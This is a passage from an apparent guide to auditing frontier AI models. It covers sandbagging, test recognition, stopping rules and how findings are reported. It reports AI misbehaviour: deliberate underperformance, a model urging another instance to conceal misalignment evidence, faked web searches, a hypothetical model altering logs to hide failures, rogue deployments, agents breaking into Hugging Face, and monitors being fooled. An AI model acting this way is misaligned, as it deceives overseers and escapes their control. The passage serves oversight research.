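In the coverage table, the team should mark cells where the model passed nearly every task, because those results give a lower bound on the model's capability but not an upper bound.

### Weak elicitation and sandbagging

A low score on a dangerous task may mean only that the auditors didn't elicit the model's full ability. The UK institute's March 2026 study, described earlier, showed this for token limits. Auditors who set the limit too low would have recorded some cyber tasks as beyond the models, however many times they repeated the runs. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 partly addresses this by plotting scores against reasoning effort instead of giving a single number.

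Kaur proposes checking the method on a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against the new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, because failure is nine times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one. If the campaign instead "succeeds" against 85% of safe models, a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A hundred prompts within one campaign count as a single trial, because the tester bases each prompt on the last.

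Sandbagging undermines even this check, because results from a control model that tries its best aren't evidence about a model that deliberately underperforms. It also means the runs aren't independent. If a model underperforms whenever it recognises a test, 2,700 runs all observe the same policy. Kaur argues that combining several kinds of test doesn't solve this, because that policy limits what they can reveal together.

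The experimental evidence that auditors struggle with sandbagging comes mainly from the UK institute's 2025 game, described earlier. The evidence for current models is less direct. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. Concealing evidence is not the same as sandbagging, but a model that does it might also underperform deliberately.

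### Tests that a model can recognise

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, often gave the tests away.

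Because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it while working, Williams and colleagues also searched the model's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how people were overseeing or scoring it. They found such signs in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. A second automated check classified such thoughts as affecting the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. This is the most direct evidence that a clean result on an alignment test may show only how the model behaves in tests.

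Replayed conversations did far better, with all three of the study's measures of awareness within a factor of 2.6 of real use. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents because the agents' tools have to return believable results. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool calls. A GPT-5.4 judge then picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Without those aids, it did so 11.6% of the time. An outside auditor would need the developer's help to use this method, but could at least add a column to the coverage table for the share of transcripts in which the model mentions being tested.

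### The tested model and the released one

Auditors can also test the right model in an environment that differs from the live product. The worst forecast by Williams and colleagues was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between OpenAI's test set-up and the live product, rather than from changes in what users asked. An outside team testing through a special account should expect similar errors, since the developer made one this large with its own model.

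The released product also has parts that many tests leave out. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for disallowed content and jailbreaks without the system-level safeguards that customers get. Sol and Terra also come with classifiers that monitor the model's activations and can stop an answer partway through, so a test of the model alone may overstate the risk to the public. The product also keeps changing after launch. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more over one model's life than between successive models, partly because OpenAI updated the system prompt. Configuration drift, one of the abstraction errors discussed earlier, is therefore common enough that every row of the coverage table needs a date and a checkpoint.

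### What white-box access adds

Deeper access helps with some of these limits. Grey-box access is enough to get next-word probabilities, which make the lower-compute version of Jones and colleagues' forecast possible. Auditors can go further with access to activations. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use them to estimate the chance of outputs that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They break the rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as five steps with a 1-in-10 chance each make up a chance of 1 in 100,000. So far, they have done this for single words in very small models.

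White-box access also lets auditors look for abilities the model doesn't show. They can tamper with the model's internals, train it further, or use probes to look for internal signs of lying, according to Charnock and colleagues. But Jones and colleagues warn that searching directly for failures can turn up ones too rare to matter in use.

None of this replaces testing the combinations of conditions an audit hasn't covered. Auditors still need to check in Swahili at low reasoning effort a probe that works in English at high reasoning effort, and they can't tell from the weights what the live product's filters will do.

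White-box work also takes time. In the UK institute's sandbagging game, the phase in which auditors could train the models took 80 person-hours, or ten person-days. The hypothetical team's average estimate for rebuilding its white-box tools was also ten person-days. In that time, the team could instead read 240 more transcripts at 20 minutes each. If it chose them at random, it would have a 91% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs. Reading transcripts is probably the better use of the time if the team is mainly worried about ordinary failures it hasn't noticed. If the model keeps remarking that it is being tested and scores oddly low on the cyber tasks, the white-box work is more useful, because 240 more transcripts of a model deliberately underperforming would look much like the first 312.

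## Changing the plan, stopping and reporting what was not done

The hypothetical team's main runs finish on the Wednesday of week two, day 8 of 15. That morning an auditor reading transcripts notices that the release version changed a log file to hide a failed step. The scanner finds two more cases among the 900 runs of that configuration. The auditors think they need 6 more person-days to find the cause, and they have only 7 in reserve.

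Regular meetings let the whole team hear about a finding like this quickly. If five auditors meet for 15 minutes every morning, the meetings take about 2.3 person-days over the audit, so they should cover only faults and surprises, such as stalled runs, a broken grader or a new kind of failure. The team can leave changes to the scope for a longer review at the end of each week. The review on the second Friday is the last useful one, because the draft goes to the developer the following Wednesday.

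### How serious a finding is

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, uses a severity scale that other auditors could adopt. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the key conclusion. A significant issue makes a claim, or part of one, meaningfully uncertain but does not overturn the key conclusion. A critical issue is likely to affect that conclusion, and METR found none.

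A finding's severity on this scale depends on its effect on the conclusion, so an alarming transcript can still be a minor issue. The altered logs are a significant issue for now. They would become critical if the model also altered logs that the team uses for scoring, because the team could no longer trust its other results. The scale can miss cases where several significant issues together undermine a conclusion, even though none would do so alone. The weekly review is a good time to check for these.

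Before spending days on a finding, auditors can ask the developer about it. METR was concerned that Anthropic's training environments might reward power-seeking. After Anthropic shared more results from its scans of those environments and described a human review, METR lowered the issue from significant to minor. Answers can also raise new doubts. Anthropic told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiments, which test whether a model can complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

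### Six days from a reserve of seven

Auditors should follow a finding in depth when the answer could change the conclusion and the work will finish before the draft is due. Otherwise they should report what they have and keep testing broadly. Suppose the team gives the follow-up a 30% chance of changing the developer's decision and a weight of 3. The earlier scoring rule gives it a score of 0.90, or 0.15 per person-day, compared with 0.02 per person-day for the repeat biology tests. The follow-up is clearly worthwhile, so the team only has to decide which work to take the days from. Four of the five biology days are still unused.

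| Plan (illustration) | Reserve left | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Report the three cases as they are | 7 days | the cause, and whether customers could trigger it |
| Take all 6 days from the reserve | 1 day | most of its cover for a late checkpoint |
| Drop the remaining biology work and take 2 days from the reserve | 5 days | the rest of the biology results |

By the earlier estimate, a new checkpoint would take about 4 person-days. If one arrives after the team has spent 6 days of its reserve, the team will be 3 days short and can take those days from biology, at a loss of 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. Dropping biology now would lose 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 whether or not a checkpoint arrives. The team should therefore spend the reserve and leave the biology work until the Monday and Tuesday of week three, so that it can still cancel that work if a checkpoint arrives.

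The team should also split the 6 auditor-days into two steps. On Thursday, two auditors check whether a fault in the harness changed the logs. If it did, the team saves the other 4 auditor-days. If the chance of that is 25%, the average total falls to 5 auditor-days. If the fault did not change the logs, the same two auditors continue on Friday and Monday, which leaves Tuesday for writing up the result.

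A team that has to cut more than this should first cut work that it hasn't begun and that scores low per day. It can easily report an unstarted module as an exclusion, but a module dropped halfway may have used up days without supporting any claim. Cutting repeats saves computing but few person-days. The 100 randomly chosen transcripts should be among the last things cut, because they are the team's main check on what its scanner misses.

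### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop when time runs out. The length of an audit then doesn't depend on what the auditors have learned, but readers may still take "three weeks" as a sign of thoroughness. METR's testing of o1-preview ended while many of the failures still looked fixable, so the scores partly reflected the time available.

Auditors can also stop when new findings become rare. But findings can become rare while many problems remain, so several days without new failure types is a better reason to change the method than to stop.

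A third rule is to stop once no further result would change the decision. More testing can still matter after a flaw makes the developer postpone the launch. If the auditors find that flaw on day 6 of a 15-day audit and stop, the developer will probably fix it and release the model a few weeks later, with whatever the auditors would have found in the other nine days.

METR (2024) suggested that when a result crosses a threshold of concern, the right response is often to pause and build better tests before taking expensive action. It added that developers would then be under pressure to build tests that give the result they want, with plenty of opportunity to do it. Auditors can make this harder by reporting the old result next to the new one.

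Stopping at a required level of confidence can mislead if the auditors keep extending the test. Suppose the team wants to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. It needs 299 runs without a failure. If there is one failure, it extends the test to 473 runs, and if there is a second, to 628. Each of these numbers is correct for a test of fixed length. But with the extensions, a model that really fails 1% of the time has three chances to pass. Its probability of passing is 5.0% at 299 runs, 2.6% at 473 and 1.8% at 628, which adds up to a little over 9% rather than the intended 5%. The team should fix the number of runs in advance, or at least report each extension.

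### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo stopped for a reason that none of these rules covers. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and another on Monday, January 26. Apollo therefore had at most eight full working days before the release on February 5, and miclchen notes that Apollo has indicated its testing time was shorter than the gap between the dates.

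In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model frequently remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment "at this stage" and asked that nobody treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Apollo co-wrote this summary with Anthropic and endorsed it. Anthropic revised the system card until at least March 6, correcting one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%, but its list of changes includes no later assessment by Apollo.

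The UK institute faced a similar obstacle and published its results. In three working days with an early snapshot, it found no instances of the model sabotaging AI safety research. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when shown a test and a real conversation and asked which was the test, the model was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 72% for Opus 4.5. The model may therefore recognise tests without mentioning them, which the institute listed as a limitation. The institute also said that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely or only when confident of escaping detection, and that it had tested few scenarios and only one kind of risk.

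Publishing a weak result has clear advantages. The institute reported that Opus 4.6 refused 26% of the safety research tasks, compared with about 60% for the two older models, and this finding doesn't depend much on whether the model thought it was being tested. Later auditors can also compare their own results with the institute's figures. Apollo's summary doesn't give the number of runs or how often the model mentioned testing, so readers can't tell how severe the problem was.

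Others may repeat the headline without its limitations. Anthropic's sabotage risk report lists external testing among the sources that found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in Opus 4.6. If Apollo had published "no egregious misalignment found", readers could easily have counted it as further evidence. METR later partly supported Apollo's caution. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was that evaluation awareness may have weakened the alignment assessment.

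Declining can also have too little effect. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the system card treats Apollo's withdrawal as a minor procedural detail when it should be a warning. The criticism is fair about how little attention the outcome received, though the card does have a separate section on it.

The best course is probably to publish the observations without drawing the conclusion. Apollo nearly did this, and only needed to include two more figures. It went further with GPT-6 Astra, publishing its figures with the warning described earlier.

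### Wording a conclusion

In the hypothetical audit, suppose the follow-up confirms the three altered logs and links them to tasks with a visible deadline. A bad conclusion would be: "Our independent three-week audit found the model safe, with only rare cases of misleading behaviour." No test could establish "safe", "rare" has no number behind it, and readers can't tell which version the auditors tested or what the developer was allowed to change. A better version, with invented details, might read:

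> From March 2 to March 20, five auditors spent 75 person-days testing checkpoint B. In 900 runs of the release configuration, on 150 tasks in English, we found three runs in which the model changed a log to hide a failed step. All three tasks had a visible deadline. We read 312 of the audit's 2,700 transcripts and relied on a scanner for the rest, so we may have missed other cases. We did not test other languages or versions made for single customers, and we draw no conclusions about them. These results no longer apply if the developer changes the checkpoint, the system prompt or the tools. The developer had two days to correct errors. It could remove confidential details but not block publication. It removed one detail, which did not affect our conclusions.

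This is much longer, and a journalist will probably quote only the second sentence, so that sentence should include the number of runs, the configuration and the language.

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 risk report is an example of a conclusion that includes its weak points. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but added that several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis. It would also have been less confident before the release, because some of its confidence came from the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident.

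The text under review can change too. Anthropic sent METR its risk report on February 11, received METR's draft review on February 25 and sent back a revised report on March 3. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommended the first, which covers the report as METR originally received it. It also promised an updated review if changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. If METR had published only the second review, readers would not have known which improvements followed from its criticism.

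According to the appendix on process, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review, and METR could say where it had done so. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which METR wants to eliminate from future agreements. METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from Opus 4.5's, and stated that no major conclusion depended on the missing information. METR also checked the five passages that Anthropic had removed from its own public report, and agreed that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk.

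Readers also need to know what money and favours an auditor receives. METR takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant number of free tokens supplied by developers. Its work would become more expensive if a developer stopped supplying them, so METR is right to disclose this.

### Assessments that don't wait for a release

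Many of the difficulties in this section come from having to finish an audit before a launch date. An auditor without that deadline can spend longer following up a finding and is less likely to have to decline for lack of time. METR tried working without a launch date for its first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed the AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026.

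Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and answered questions about the model's abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to find and shut it down.

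This conclusion draws on evidence that a short test before release can't provide. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) used incidents that the companies reported privately, six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks. It put little weight on staged tests of misbehaviour, so evaluation awareness mattered less than it did for Apollo. A METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled its monitoring software with modest effort, although the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR says this breadth of evidence let it state a bound on risk without the caveats that its previous projects had needed.

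The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor changes for accuracy or to add information. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, however, it could have left the project without public notice. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, the published results will be too favourable.

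The companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned these redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that it set a high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. It did so partly to preserve working relationships. These admissions make the report more credible, but they also show how much a voluntary project depends on the companies' willingness to take part.

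Periodic assessments also go out of date. METR published the report on May 19, nine weeks after the assessment window closed, and warned that robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. METR lists a second exercise for August to October 2026, more than four months after the first window closed. It has continued to do audits tied to releases, testing GPT-5.6 Sol between the two windows and Claude Opus 5.5 during the second exercise. Along with the questions it recommends asking about a developer's internal AI, described earlier, METR proposes how developers could work with it to produce and share the evidence.

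### Auditors who stay

A more ambitious version keeps outside evaluators inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), from the research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes centring the work on verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that this is possible yet, because companies don't make structured claims that can be cleanly tested. Cotra also thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months, which is a reason to avoid long gaps between assessments.

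In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team the same access as its own employees. An Arabic-language news report, Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, describes laptops, office space and the use of internal tools. The developer's rights are narrower than in METR's earlier work that year:

| METR's work in 2026 | Could a developer stop publication? | What it could remove |
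|---|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4.6 risk report, March | yes, by a general veto | sensitive information, with METR free to say so |
| Frontier Risk Report, May | no, but it could withdraw silently beforehand | its own non-public information, often without a note |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June | yes, because OpenAI had to approve the post | confidential material, by informal understanding |
| Team inside Anthropic, from October | no | kinds of information agreed in advance, with METR free to describe the removals |

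Employee-level access also gives auditors far more to read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their capacity keeping up. His firm sells security services, but the hypothetical team has much the same problem with its 2,700 transcripts, all from a single model.

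Working on site does not guarantee a broad scope. The episode in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face lasted two months, but The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI restricted the outside investigation to one week of it and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. Embedded evaluators may also have business ties to the developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to act as an embedded evaluator, although the two companies already run a joint business group.

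Brundage and colleagues would combine the approaches. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance at regular intervals, do extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for anything that changes quickly. This suits the problem, but it leaves a small team little time for each release. Suppose the hypothetical auditors have 225 person-days a year for one developer and spend 150 of them on two periodic assessments. If the developer releases a model every two months, they have 12.5 person-days left for each release. Setting up the hypothetical audit took 12, so checks this short would be practical only if the accounts and the harness stayed in place between releases.
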